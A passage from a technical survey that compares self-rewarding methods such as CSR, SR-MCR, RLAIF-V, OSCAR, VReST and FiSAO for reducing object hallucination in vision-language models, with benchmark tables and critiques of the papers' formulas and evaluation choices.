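Three rounds of CSR lowered the 7B model's CHAIR_S from 48.8 to 21.0 and its CHAIR_I from 14.9 to 6.0. LLaVA-Bench, where plain self-judgement had lowered the score, rose from 63.4 to 71.1. Zhou and colleagues continued to five rounds and also report the average length of the captions:

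| Round | CHAIR_S, 7B | Length, 7B | LLaVA-Bench, 7B | CHAIR_S, 13B | Length, 13B | LLaVA-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 89 | 63.4 | 48.3 | 90 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 81 | 69.7 | 36.0 | 99 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 83 | 70.4 | 36.0 | 105 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 83 | 71.1 | 28.0 | 108 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 81 | 71.0 | 27.4 | 112 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 82 | 71.3 | 28.0 | 102 | 74.0 |

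Most of the improvement came in the first round, which produced 80% of the 7B model's drop in CHAIR_S over three rounds. In rounds four and five, the 7B model's average score rose by only 0.15 points per round, and the 13B model's average fell from 71.95 to 71.73.

The plateau may be partly due to the candidates becoming harder to tell apart. The average gap between preferred and rejected rewards fell from 0.033 in the first round to 0.025 in the second, and then stayed near 0.026. A smaller gap makes it more likely that an error by CLIP reverses the order of the two answers, although Zhou and colleagues present it on their project page as a benefit, because it means the model's worst answers have improved. The model may also have had less to learn because every round repeated the same prompts and images.

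After three rounds, the 13B model hallucinated less even though its captions were 20% longer, so shorter text can't explain the improvement. By the same rough calculation as for plain self-judgement, the two CHAIR values imply about 4.3 objects per caption both before and after training, so much of the extra text seems to name no new objects. In one example, the third-round caption for a picture of a red bus ends with a remark about the "lively and engaging ride".

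More than half of the 7B model's average gain comes from the two CHAIR figures. Scores on other tests of visual recognition changed much less. Accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and from 62.0% to 62.3% on GQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. Training may have changed what the model mentions more than it changed what the model can recognise.

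CSR also did better on CHAIR_S than methods with outside supervision, including RLHF-V, which uses human corrections of hallucinations and reached 29.7. Zhou and colleagues took most of the rival results from an earlier paper and did not rerun those methods under identical conditions. They applied CSR to one other model, Vila 7B. Three rounds lowered its CHAIR_S only from 31.0 to 28.0, but raised its score on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, from 34.9 to 39.8.

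### The theorem

Zhou and colleagues also argue mathematically for adding the image score, using a simple linear model in place of the language model. The image and the text prompt are vectors. The true answer is a weighted combination of the two plus noise, and the model's answer combines them with its own weights. R_T becomes minus the squared distance between an answer and the model's average answer, and R_I becomes the inner product of the image's and the answer's CLIP vectors. The preferred answer maximises the weighted sum of R_T and R_I.

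The theorem assumes that the important content of the true answer comes mostly from the image, but that the model's answers depend mostly on the text prompt. Under those assumptions, giving the image score some weight leads to a lower error after the next round than giving it none.

A version with single numbers shows why. Let the true answer be an image signal v, and let the model ignore the picture and answer with a text signal t, where v and t are independent and each has a variance of 1. The answer that maximises the reward is then t + cv, where c is positive and grows with the weight on the image score. The best linear estimate of v from this answer has an average squared error of

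$$\frac{1}{1+c^2}$$

When the image score has no weight, c is 0 and the error is 1 because t contains no information about v. When c is 1, the error is 0.5.

The paper describes λ = 1 as the case without the image score, but in its reward formula λ multiplies the image score, so λ = 1 would mean using the image score alone. The proof puts λ on the language term instead, without saying so. This labelling mistake doesn't invalidate the argument, but it means that λ = 0.9 in the experiments corresponds to λ = 0.1 in the theorem. The proof would not work with λ = 1 in the original formula, because the reward would then be only an inner product, which grows without limit as the answer vector gets longer and so has no maximum.

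The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. If a model neglects the image, the answer depends on the image, and CLIP represents the image accurately, then rewarding agreement with CLIP will help. The theorem assumes that CLIP's vectors recover the image's underlying signal, apart from noise, and that data is unlimited. It also gives each answer a single score, so it doesn't justify scoring by sentence. It proves only that some useful weight exists, not how large that weight should be.

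### SR-MCR and its five cues

By late 2025, the idea of combining several cheap scores had reached newer models and GRPO. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, present SR-MCR, which trains Qwen2.5-VL to write a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. The reward combines five cues:

| Cue | What the program computes | Tool |
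|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | average cosine between each sentence of the reasoning and the final answer | Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into vectors |
| Lexical fidelity | overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer (ROUGE-L) | none |
| Non-redundancy | 1 minus the share of two-word sequences that are repeats | none |
| Visual grounding | for each thing mentioned, the best cosine with any detected region of the image, averaged over mentions | an entity recogniser, the object detector DETR, and CLIP |
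| Step coherence | how strongly each reasoning step entails the next, averaged over steps | DeBERTa, a model that classifies logical relations between texts |

By the definition of a self-critic reward, these cues are mainly external verifiers, even more so than CSR's CLIP score, although Zhang and colleagues call them "self-referential". Qwen2.5-VL, the model in training, generates the text but does not output a judgment of it, and other networks do most of the scoring.

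The step coherence formula takes the smaller of e and 1 − c for each pair of neighbouring steps, where e is the probability that the first step entails the second and c is the probability that they contradict each other. Models such as DeBERTa normally split probability among entailment, contradiction and neither, so e can't be larger than 1 − c. The formula then always returns e, which makes the 1 − c term redundant. A step that adds a new observation from the image usually doesn't follow from the previous step, so it scores as badly as a contradiction would, and the formula favours steps that restate earlier ones.

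Visual grounding has a different weakness. Entity recognisers usually look for names, dates and quantities, so a common noun such as "cup" may never count as a mention. If it does, its score is the cosine between the word and the most similar region that the detector found. For the invented cup in the caption of the cat photo, that region is probably the bowl. The score should be lower than a real cup's, but the formula sets no threshold below which an object counts as absent.

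### Weights and confidence

Before combining the cues, the program clips extreme values and rescales each cue to between 0 and 1, which avoids the mismatch in CSR's printed formula. Each cue's weight then depends on an estimate of its reliability:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, \text{Relia}_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha\, \text{Relia}_j)}$$

A cue's reliability can be its correlation with accuracy on a small labelled set or a label-free measure, such as the inverse of the cue's variance. With α = 5, for example, a cue with a correlation of 0.4 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.2. Inverse variance is a questionable substitute, since a cue that gives every answer nearly the same score would look very reliable.

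Zhang and colleagues describe the method as label-free but also write that, without reference answers, it uses only visual grounding, non-redundancy and step coherence. This is odd because the two cues it would drop compare the reasoning with the model's own answer, which is always available. The training sets, ScienceQA and Visual7W, include correct answers, so it is unclear whether the main results relied on those answers.

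A last factor, which the paper calls cooling, adjusts the combined reward R for the model's confidence:

$$R_{\text{adj}} = R^{\gamma} \cdot \sigma\big(\kappa(\bar\ell - c)\big)$$

ℓ̄ is the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model is confident. The suggested constants are γ = 1, κ = 5 and c = 0.1. With these values, an answer keeps 65% of its reward if every token has a probability of 0.8, but only 38% if the model is certain of every token. This factor therefore penalises confidence, which CSR's likelihood score rewards.

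The paper's supplement reverses the sign inside the function, so the factor suppresses uncertain answers instead. The supplement's proofs of robustness to noisy rewards rely on that version. The two versions would have opposite effects on a confident hallucination. The training loss also differs between the main text and the supplement. The main text multiplies each answer's log-probability ratio by its adjusted reward, which is never negative, while the supplement first subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO normally does.

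### Results on Qwen2.5-VL

On six benchmarks, SR-MCR raised the 7B model's average score from 74.8 to 81.4 and the 3B model's from 70.7 to 74.6. These gains are much larger than Qwen2.5-VL's in VideoSAVi, though the tasks and training data were different. The 7B model's score on MMMU, which tests many academic subjects, rose from 50.3 to 67.6, accounting for 44% of its total gain across the six benchmarks. The 3B model gained only 4.7 points on MMMU. On HallBench, the hallucination test in the set, the 7B model's score rose from 56.0 to 59.4.

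Removing one cue at a time from the 7B model's reward had these effects:

| Reward | Average, 7B |
|---|---|
| All five cues | 81.4 |
| Without lexical fidelity | 80.9 |
| Without semantic consistency | 80.5 |
| Without non-redundancy | 80.2 |
| Without visual grounding | 78.5 |
| Without step coherence | 78.1 |
| Visual grounding and step coherence only | 80.7 |

Most of the gain comes from visual grounding and step coherence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all five cues matter, but removing non-redundancy alone gave a lower score than removing it together with the semantic and lexical cues. Differences of half a point are probably too small to interpret without repeated runs. Training without the cooling factor gave 79.6. A simpler procedure, which picked the best of four answers by the same reward and fine-tuned on it, reached 78.7, so well over half of the gain did not require reinforcement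 learning.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the reasoning of the trained and untrained 7B models on 100 questions, and it chose the trained model's reasoning in 90.8% of cases. Length may have contributed to this result, since the training curves include a "length reward" that is not among the five cues and that rose sharply during training. One of the successful examples printed in the paper also suggests that the reward does not prevent empty reasoning. When asked for the colour of a suitcase, the model correctly chose brown but explained that "a consistent tone suggests a deliberate design choice".

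One experiment replaced all the tools with the model's own judgement, using the 7B model's rating of its reasoning, from 0 to 1, as the reward. MMMU improved to 55.2, but the HallBench score was 46.1, far below the 59.4 with outside tools. On V\*Bench, which tests fine visual detail, self-rating lowered the score from 78.5 to 77.8, while the tools raised it to 80.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to hallucinations, which the model also accepts when it rates itself but a separate detector may not share.

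The paper reports that self-rating lowers the HallBench score by 2.2 points from a base of 48.3, but that base is the 3B model's score. The main results give 56.0 for the untrained 7B model. From that base, self-rating would lower the score by 9.9 points, and the tools would raise it by 3.4 points rather than 11.1. A test on further architectures also lists a base model as InternVL2-8B with scores identical to those given elsewhere for InternVL3-8B, and a column headed MME contains results from ChartQA, a test of reading charts. The direction of the comparison is plausible, but these errors make the exact sizes of the effects hard to trust.

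## Scoring single claims and steps with yes-or-no questions

Rating a whole answer from 0 to 1, as the self-rating experiment in SR-MCR did, requires a model to assess every detail at once. Other methods give the same model a yes-or-no question about a single claim, sentence or reasoning step, and compute the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They rely on the model's ability to recognise errors that it would make when writing freely.

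### Why checking can be easier than writing

LLaVA-1.5 once described a clock on a wall that had none, but answered "No" when researchers asked whether there was a clock in the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* and call the difference the generative-discriminative gap. They argue that the earlier text in a long description makes certain objects likely to come next, while a short question about one object reduces that influence.

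A toy calculation shows when this should work. Suppose the model multiplies the odds that the text suggests for an object by the odds that the picture suggests. In the cat photo, the words "A bowl and a" might favour "cup" by 6 to 1, while the picture counts against a cup by 4 to 1. All the numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Odds from the text | Odds from the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
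| Writing after "A bowl and a" | 6:1 | 1:4 | 1.5:1, writes "cup" |
| Neutral question | 1:1 | 1:4 | 1:4, says no |
| Neutral question, cup-sized area too blurred to read | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1, guesses |
| Neutral question, model mistakes a vase for a cup | 1:1 | 2:1 | 2:1, says yes |
| Question to a model inclined to agree | 5:1 | 1:4 | 1.25:1, says yes |

The gap should therefore exist when the model has encoded the cup's absence but the preceding words have more influence on its output. It should disappear when the vision encoder has missed or misidentified the object, and shrink when the question is as hard as the original task. For example, checking whether there are 17 people in a crowd still requires counting them, and checking the answer to a geometry problem may require solving it.

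To measure the gap, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, asked it whether each object it had hallucinated was in the image, and deleted the objects for which it answered "No". CHAIR_S fell from 49.0 to 36.0 and CHAIR_I from 14.3 to 9.3, which implies that the model answered "No" for just under 40% of the hallucinated objects. But they asked only about hallucinated objects, so a model that always answered "No" would have got a perfect result.

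Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, asked models about real objects as well as invented ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" for 44–62% of the objects they had invented. In 90–95% of random pairs of one real and one invented object, the real one got the higher probability of "Yes". This statistic, the AUROC, would be 50% for a judge that couldn't tell them apart. The gap therefore persists in the newer model.

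The results only partly support the usual explanation for the judge's accuracy, which is that it doesn't see the earlier text. Across four models, the share of invented objects rose from 3–8% in the first third of a caption to 21–41% in the last third. Accumulating text could cause this rise, but so could a tendency to name obvious objects first. Adding the caption to the question lowered the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.027, so hiding the earlier text seems to explain little of the judge's accuracy, and asking directly about one object may matter more.

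### Counting rejected claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, turn each answer into a list of short questions. The model first samples several answers to the same prompt. A language model then splits each answer into separate claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and rewrites them as questions, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A multimodal model, the labeller, sees the image and gives a probability for "Yes" and one for "No". The answer's score is minus the number of claims that the labeller rejects:

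$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{\,c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}\big|$$

For the caption of the cat photo, the probabilities of "Yes" might be 0.97 for the cat on the chair, 0.90 for the bowl on the table and 0.30 for the cup. If "No" has the remaining probability each time, the labeller rejects only the cup claim and the caption scores −1. A version without the cup scores 0 and becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair. The program keeps at most two pairs per prompt and discards pairs with very short preferred answers, so that the average difference in length stays below one word.

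Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the share of claims rejected instead of the count. An answer with two rejected claims out of ten scores better on share than one with one out of four, but worse on count. The count worked better in their tests. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs ranked by count and 83.3% of those ranked by share. After training with the count, 13.3% of image descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 27.1% after training with the share. Scoring by share lets a model offset an error by adding safe claims. The count has the opposite weakness, because an extra claim can lower the score but never raise it.

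In the self-labelling experiment, OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, both wrote the answers and judged the claims. Training ran for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. The labeller was a version of OmniLMM from before its developers' preference training, and it apparently stayed fixed while the writer changed. Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, split the answers into claims and rewrote them as yes-or-no questions. It had no access to the image, so it added no visual knowledge.

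| Test | OmniLMM | After self-labelling | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| MHumanEval: answers in which people found a hallucination | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench: answers in which GPT-4 found a hallucination | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER: accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar: general visual ability | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

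The largest gain is in reducing invented objects in long descriptions, where the gap should be widest. On MHumanEval, which covers all kinds of hallucination, the number of faulty answers fell from 77 to 52 out of 146. On MMHal-Bench it fell only from 35 to 31 out of 96, a change small enough to be noise.

A separate comparison suggests that much of the improvement comes from asking narrow questions. When the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT labelled answers claim by claim, people agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when it graded whole answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 54.5% of its descriptions before training, 53.1% after training on the whole-answer grades and 20.6% after training on the claim scores. Ties counted as agreement, which raises both agreement figures. The labeller was also a different model from the one being trained. With OmniLMM as the labeller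 for LLaVA, agreement was 90.0% and the share of descriptions with invented objects fell to 33.0%.

The experiments also only partly support the idea that a model learns best from its own text. Preference pairs from OmniLMM's first round reduced hallucination in four other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. But when Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in another dataset with human-written ones, the trained model's rate of faulty descriptions was 25.7% instead of 10.1%. Taking both answers in a pair from the same source may matter more than whether that source is the model being trained.

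After training, the model can score new answers without questions, by averaging the change in each token's log-probability since training began. Choosing the best of 16 answers this way further reduced the faulty answers on MHumanEval, from 52 to 43.

### Rewarding sentences during a search

Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, uses the gap to build training data. It writes a description one sentence at a time with a tree search, which tries several next sentences and completes the description from each. The scores of the completed descriptions count towards the value of the earlier sentences, so an accurate sentence can lose value if it tends to lead to a hallucination.

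Each candidate sentence gets two scores. For the first, the program asks the model whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image and takes the probability of "No". The second depends on the completed description y:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{``No''} \mid \text{image}, \text{sentence}) + g(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{10}$$

Here q is the model's own rating of the description, from 0 to 10, for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition. The gate g is 1 if every object the program recognises in the description appears in COCO's labels for the image, and 0 otherwise. A sentence with a probability of 0.8 whose completed description is rated 7 gets a value of 1.5. If the description contains one invented object, the value is 0.8.

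The gate is an answer key, so OSCAR is not purely self-scoring. The question used to measure the gap named one object, while the self-check covers all the objects in a sentence, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the actual reward is.

DPO then trains on the best and worst complete descriptions and on pairs of alternative sentences from the same point in the search. Each round uses 120,000 pairs. After three rounds, CHAIR_S had fallen from 49.0 to 27.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.8 to 5.4 for the 13B version. A one-round experiment with the 7B model separates the parts of the reward:

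| Reward | Tree search | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 49.0 |
| Self-check only | no | 46.7 |
| Self-check only | yes | 45.6 |
| Gated rating only | yes | 44.0 |
| Both | yes | 32.0 |

The self-check alone lowers CHAIR_S by 3.4 points at most. It helps far more when combined with the answer key, perhaps because the gate gives zero to every description with an invented object, which is about half of LLaVA's, and the self-check can still rank those. One baseline doesn't fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues describe it as using the same hallucination reward with beam search instead of tree search, and it reached 38.4, much better than the 46.7 for the self-check without tree search. It may have included the gate or trained for more rounds.

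The gate and CHAIR both compare descriptions with COCO's object labels, so the model is trained on nearly the same measure it is tested on. The share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell on AMBER, a benchmark with other images, from 7.6% to 4.5% for the 7B model. Its score on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose only from 85.9 to 86.2, so training may mostly have changed what the model mentions, as it may have with CSR.

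Chen and colleagues also argue that learning from a stronger model makes hallucination worse, because the student has to describe details it can't see. After LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of its AMBER descriptions with an invented object doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%. But Wang and Lai measured 60.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B itself, whose descriptions were about three times as long as LLaVA's. The student may have learned to write longer descriptions from its teacher. The share of mentioned objects that were invented, a fairer measure, rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%.

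### Scoring reasoning steps

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VReST*, apply yes-or-no questions to reasoning. Each step consists of a sub-question and its answer. The model reads the image and all the steps so far, and then answers two questions, whether the sub-questions are useful and whether the latest answer is correct. The step's reward is the geometric mean of the two probabilities of "Yes":

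$$R = \sqrt{P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{useful?}) \cdot P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{correct?})}$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the reward is √0.36, or 0.6. If the second probability drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.3, while an ordinary average would still be 0.5. A useful question therefore can't make up for an answer that the model scores as likely wrong.

VReST uses this score to guide a tree search when the model answers a question. It doesn't update the weights, so the score is not a training reward, although the same formula could serve as one. The search runs ten times, tries five alternatives for each new step and finally picks the path with the highest average reward. All the tests used Qwen2-VL-7B:

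| Method | MathVista | MathVision | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55.7 | 18.4 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote over ordinary reasoning | 62.3 | 21.7 | 30.9 |
| VReST, highest-scoring path | 64.5 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| VReST, majority vote over paths | 65.4 | 28.3 | 38.1 |

MathVista and MathVision contain math problems with pictures, and CharXiv contains questions about scientific charts. Choosing the highest-scoring path beat an ordinary majority vote by 2 to 5 points, which on MathVision is about 15 of 304 questions. Voting over the paths did even better, by 5 points on CharXiv, so the self-score seems more useful for finding good candidates than for picking the best one.

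Reasoning is also harder to self-check. The judge reads the steps that led to the answer, so a persuasive mistake in an early step can mislead both the writer and the judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model's biases and errors can spread through the reward in this way.

### Claims that never become questions

A method can check only the claims that reach the judge. RLAIF-V's splitting prompt tells the language model to leave out opinions and subjective statements, but these can contain factual claims. For example, "the cheerful waiter makes the café feel welcoming" is an opinion that also implies there is a waiter. If the language model leaves out the sentence, the judge can't check that claim, and the answer isn't penalized if the waiter is invented.

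Rewriting claims as questions can also cause scoring errors. The prompt for this step requires negative words to be kept, so "There is no dog on the sofa" becomes "Is there no dog on the sofa?" A model might answer "No" to mean there is no dog, and the program would then count an accurate claim as rejected.

Wang and Lai measured a related problem with fixed word lists. In their method, a judge is asked about each object as the model writes it. If the judge rejects the object, the program goes back and blocks the word. On 500 AMBER images, checking only the benchmark's official vocabulary removed every invented object within that vocabulary, but invented objects outside it rose from 153 to 210, partly because the model described rejected objects in other words. With a much larger vocabulary, the total number of invented objects fell from 312 to 9, but the descriptions also lost 24% of the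 real objects. The method works during generation and involves no training, but a reward that checked only a fixed word list could teach a model to make the same substitutions.

### The tendency to answer yes

When a model accepts an invented object, it may have misread the picture or it may be biased towards answering yes. Wang and Lai's models still answered yes for 38–56% of the objects they had invented, but that rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two causes. A uniform bias towards yes would raise every probability without changing their order, so if that were the only problem, a stricter cut-off would correct it.

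A stricter cut-off helps a lot. When the program rejected the 35% of objects with the lowest probabilities of "Yes", the number of invented objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's COCO captions fell from 313 to 21, not counting words that CHAIR wrongly counts as objects. The captions also lost 199 of their 1,212 real objects. Many of the invented objects that the model had accepted must therefore have had lower probabilities than most real ones, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them completely.

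The right cut-off also varies between models. Rejecting 35% of objects requires a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. RLAIF-V's rule amounts to a fixed cut-off of one half, so a model that leans strongly towards "Yes" would rarely reject anything, and many answers would tie at zero. VReST keeps the probabilities themselves, which preserves the order of two steps even if both scores are too high. In OSCAR, "No" is the favourable answer, so a model that leans towards "Yes" would give accurate sentences lower scores instead.

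The model's internal state seems to contain some of the information missing from its yes-or-no answers. Wang and Lai trained a simple classifier on that state as the model writes an object, using labels derived from other internal signals instead of human annotations. The classifier placed 68–82% of the invented objects that the model accepted among the riskiest 35% of objects, compared with 17–29% of the accepted real objects. Combining it with the yes-or-no answers raised the AUROC from 0.90–0.95 to 0.92–0.96. This gain is small overall, but it comes from errors the questions miss.

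### What the answer leaves out

Questions about the claims in an answer can't detect what the answer leaves out. Under RLAIF-V's rule, an empty answer would get the best possible score, zero, and "A cat sleeps on a chair" would tie with a full and accurate description of the room. Balancing the length of preferred and rejected answers limits this problem, but a model can still fill the same number of words with remarks that contain no checkable claim.

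OSCAR's quality rating does not reward completeness either, since it covers only consistency, fluency and repetition. On AMBER, the share of labelled objects mentioned in the descriptions fell from 49.6% to 45.7% for the 7B model and from 50.9% to 47.6% for the 13B model. These losses are modest next to the fall in hallucination, but a drop would be expected from this reward. In Chen and colleagues' example, the trained model's description of a man at a cluttered table ends with "everyday objects and personal items", a phrase too vague for a yes-or-no question to refute.

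## Scoring tokens with the vision encoder

RLAIF-V can detect an invented cup with a question about it, but it then combines the result into one score for the whole answer. FiSAO scores the word "cup" itself, without a question, by comparing it with the picture using CLIP, whose vision encoder is the one LLaVA-1.5 uses.

### Why one noun needs its own score

Credit assignment means deciding how much of a reward each token should get. If a long description mentions a cup that isn't in the image and the whole description gets a single score, the model needs many samples to learn that "cup" was the problem. It can learn this only because descriptions with the cup score slightly worse on average than those without it.

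The number of samples this takes depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose, for illustration, that an invented cup lowers a description's score by 0.2 points, while everything else makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. With n descriptions that mention the cup and n that don't, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2/n). The effect reaches twice its standard error when n is about 200, or 400 descriptions in total, whereas a reliable score on the word "cup" itself would need only one description.

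*ASTERISM* (2026) lists several ways to divide a single reward among tokens. PPO's value function estimates a separate advantage for each token. VinePPO restarts generation from intermediate points and averages the outcomes, and other methods train a separate model to score each step. FiSAO needs none of these estimates because its scorer rates the word directly.

### The study behind the method

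In *Fine-Grained Verifiers*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 caption 5,000 random images from COCO's training set. They used CHAIR to sort the objects mentioned in the captions into real and invented ones. They compared two scores, one for the object word and one for the sentence. Each score is the dot product of the text's vector and the image's vector.

Invented objects generally had lower word scores than real ones, but the two groups' sentence scores largely overlapped, and both peaked between 60 and 70 on the paper's scale. Sentence scores also separated the groups poorly for InstructBLIP, another model from 2023.

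Part of this overlap is unavoidable. In "A bowl and a cup stand on the table", all three objects get the sentence's score, although two are real and one is invented. The study also pools all the images, although CLIP scores may be higher for some pictures than for others. CSR compares sentences about the same picture, and the pooled plots don't show whether that ranking works. CSR's own ablation does give FiSAO some support, since the CLIP score alone raised the 7B model's average by only 0.9 points.

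The word scores also overlap somewhat, but Cui and colleagues show this only as curves. They don't report a number such as the AUROC, so their scorer is hard to compare with the yes-or-no questions that Wang and Lai tested.

Their second argument is that sentence scores have almost no correlation (−0.01) with either BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how much wording a caption shares with human-written captions. This is weak evidence about hallucination, because a caption that wrongly replaces "bowl" with "cup" loses one matching word, while an accurate caption that is worded differently can lose many. Rohrbach and colleagues had already found that CIDEr, a related metric, could rise while hallucination increased.

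The captions were also a poor fit for these metrics. COCO's reference captions are single short sentences, and the BLEU scores in the plots stay below about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The CIDEr scores are practically zero, probably because the usual version penalises differences in length. Because nearly every caption scores at the bottom of the scale, we can learn little about the reward from a correlation near zero. Cui and colleagues also don't report this correlation for the word scores, so the test doesn't compare the two levels.

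### From a CLIP score to a reward

Before training, the program collects answers from the model, separates real from invented objects using ground-truth labels, and averages the CLIP scores of each group. The averages are μ_gt for real objects and μ_hal for invented ones. A margin m then sets an upper boundary U = μ_gt + m and a lower boundary L = μ_hal − m. A token with CLIP score S gets the reward

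$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S-U}{S_{\max}-U} - \xi D & \text{if it is a listed object word and } S > U \\[2ex] \dfrac{S-L}{(\mu_{gt}-m)-S_{\min}} - \xi D & \text{if it is a listed object word and } S < L \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest possible scores. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the reference copy. ξ is 0.2.

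For the caption of the cat photo, suppose that μ_gt is 65, μ_hal is 50 and the scores range from 20 to 100. With the paper's margin of 10, the boundaries are 75 and 40. All the scores below are invented:

| Word | CLIP score | Reward before the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 85 | 0.40 |
| bowl | 78 | 0.12 |
| chair | 70 | 0 |
| table | 60 | 0 |
| cup | 32 | −0.23 |
| "sleeps", "on", "the" and other unlisted words | none | 0 |

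PPO then makes "cat" and "bowl" more probable in this context and "cup" less probable. The second denominator contains μ_gt, although μ_hal would make it symmetric with the first. If μ_gt is a misprint, the cup's reward is −0.40.

The upper boundary lies ten points above the average real object, so most real objects probably earn no reward. Most invented ones probably receive no penalty for the same reason. This keeps unreliable scores in the middle from affecting the model, but errors at the extremes still do. A tiny but real cup in the background could score 32, and a vase that looks like a cup could raise the score for the word "cup" to 78.

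The published objective multiplies each token's probability ratio by that token's own reward, so only "cup" is penalized, even though the words "A bowl and a" already called for a second object. The model might learn to name a different object there. The formula also has no KL penalty in the zero case, so nothing keeps most of the text close to the reference model. The code may differ on both points.

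### What the score takes from outside

FiSAO uses the model's own visual encoder, but its two averages depend on object labels that the model doesn't produce. Cui and colleagues' description of the method as using no additional data or external tools is therefore only partly true. The labels determine only these two numbers for the whole of training, so they contribute much less than SIMA's reference answers, which supply facts about each picture.

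The list of object words also comes from outside sources. It begins with 1,204 labels from COCO and the large-vocabulary object detector Detic. Adding plurals and synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet expands it to 5,678 words. The expansion ignores context, so the synonyms for "cat" include "purge" and "chuck", and those for "chair" include "moderate" and "lead". In "The steps lead to a door", the program would treat "lead" as an object and compare it with the picture. The printed sample also lists two ethnic slurs as synonyms for "taco", and these slurs could in principle earn a positive reward.

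The text encoder that turns each word into a vector also comes from outside the model, as in CSR. Generation and scoring share the vision encoder, so an error in how it encodes the image can affect both the answer and its score. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's errors can spread through the reward.

Words for attributes, relations and counts get no reward unless they are on the list. In one example from the paper, two models caption an image of people standing near an elephant. The trained model's caption places the elephant towards the right side of the image, while the original model's places it in the centre. FiSAO's reward does not depend on which position is correct.

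### Results

Training used 8,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data, which both models had already seen. It took about six hours for LLaVA-1.5-7B and ten for InstructBLIP-13B on four A100 GPUs. Cui and colleagues measured CHAIR on 500 COCO validation images. The caption score in the table is the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, multiplied by 100.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE | Caption score |
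|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.3 | 11.3 | 85.9 | 56.6 |
| with human preferences | 38.7 | 11.3 | 81.5 | 50.4 |
| with POVID | 35.2 | 8.3 | 86.9 | 57.3 |
| with FiSAO | 39.9 | 9.9 | 85.7 | 61.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 60.3 | 11.9 | 84.8 | 65.5 |
| with POVID | 51.5 | 10.5 | 84.6 | 66.5 |
| with FiSAO | 42.2 | 8.8 | 83.7 | 66.7 |

POVID trains on preference pairs whose rejected answers contain deliberately induced hallucinations. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced both CHAIR scores more than FiSAO did, although it needs extra data and a GPT model. FiSAO did better on InstructBLIP. FiSAO slightly lowered POPE scores on both models, so there is no sign that either model got better at recognising which objects are present.

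On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell by 27% but CHAIR_I by only 12%. The rough formula used earlier for self-judgement gives a fall in objects per caption from 6.5 to 4.9. If captions had still mentioned 6.5 objects, the new CHAIR_I would give a CHAIR_S of about 49, so fewer mentions could account for roughly two-thirds of the drop in CHAIR_S.

The separate caption test is consistent with this. BLEU and CIDEr rose, but METEOR, which gives more weight to covering the reference caption, fell from 0.293 to 0.281. A model trained directly on CHAIR could exploit it in this way, so *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) proposes a reward that also counts recall. FiSAO doesn't train on CHAIR, but it doesn't penalize omissions either.

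The choice of margin raises a further doubt:

| Margin | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.3 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 53.3 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 56.5 | 13.6 |

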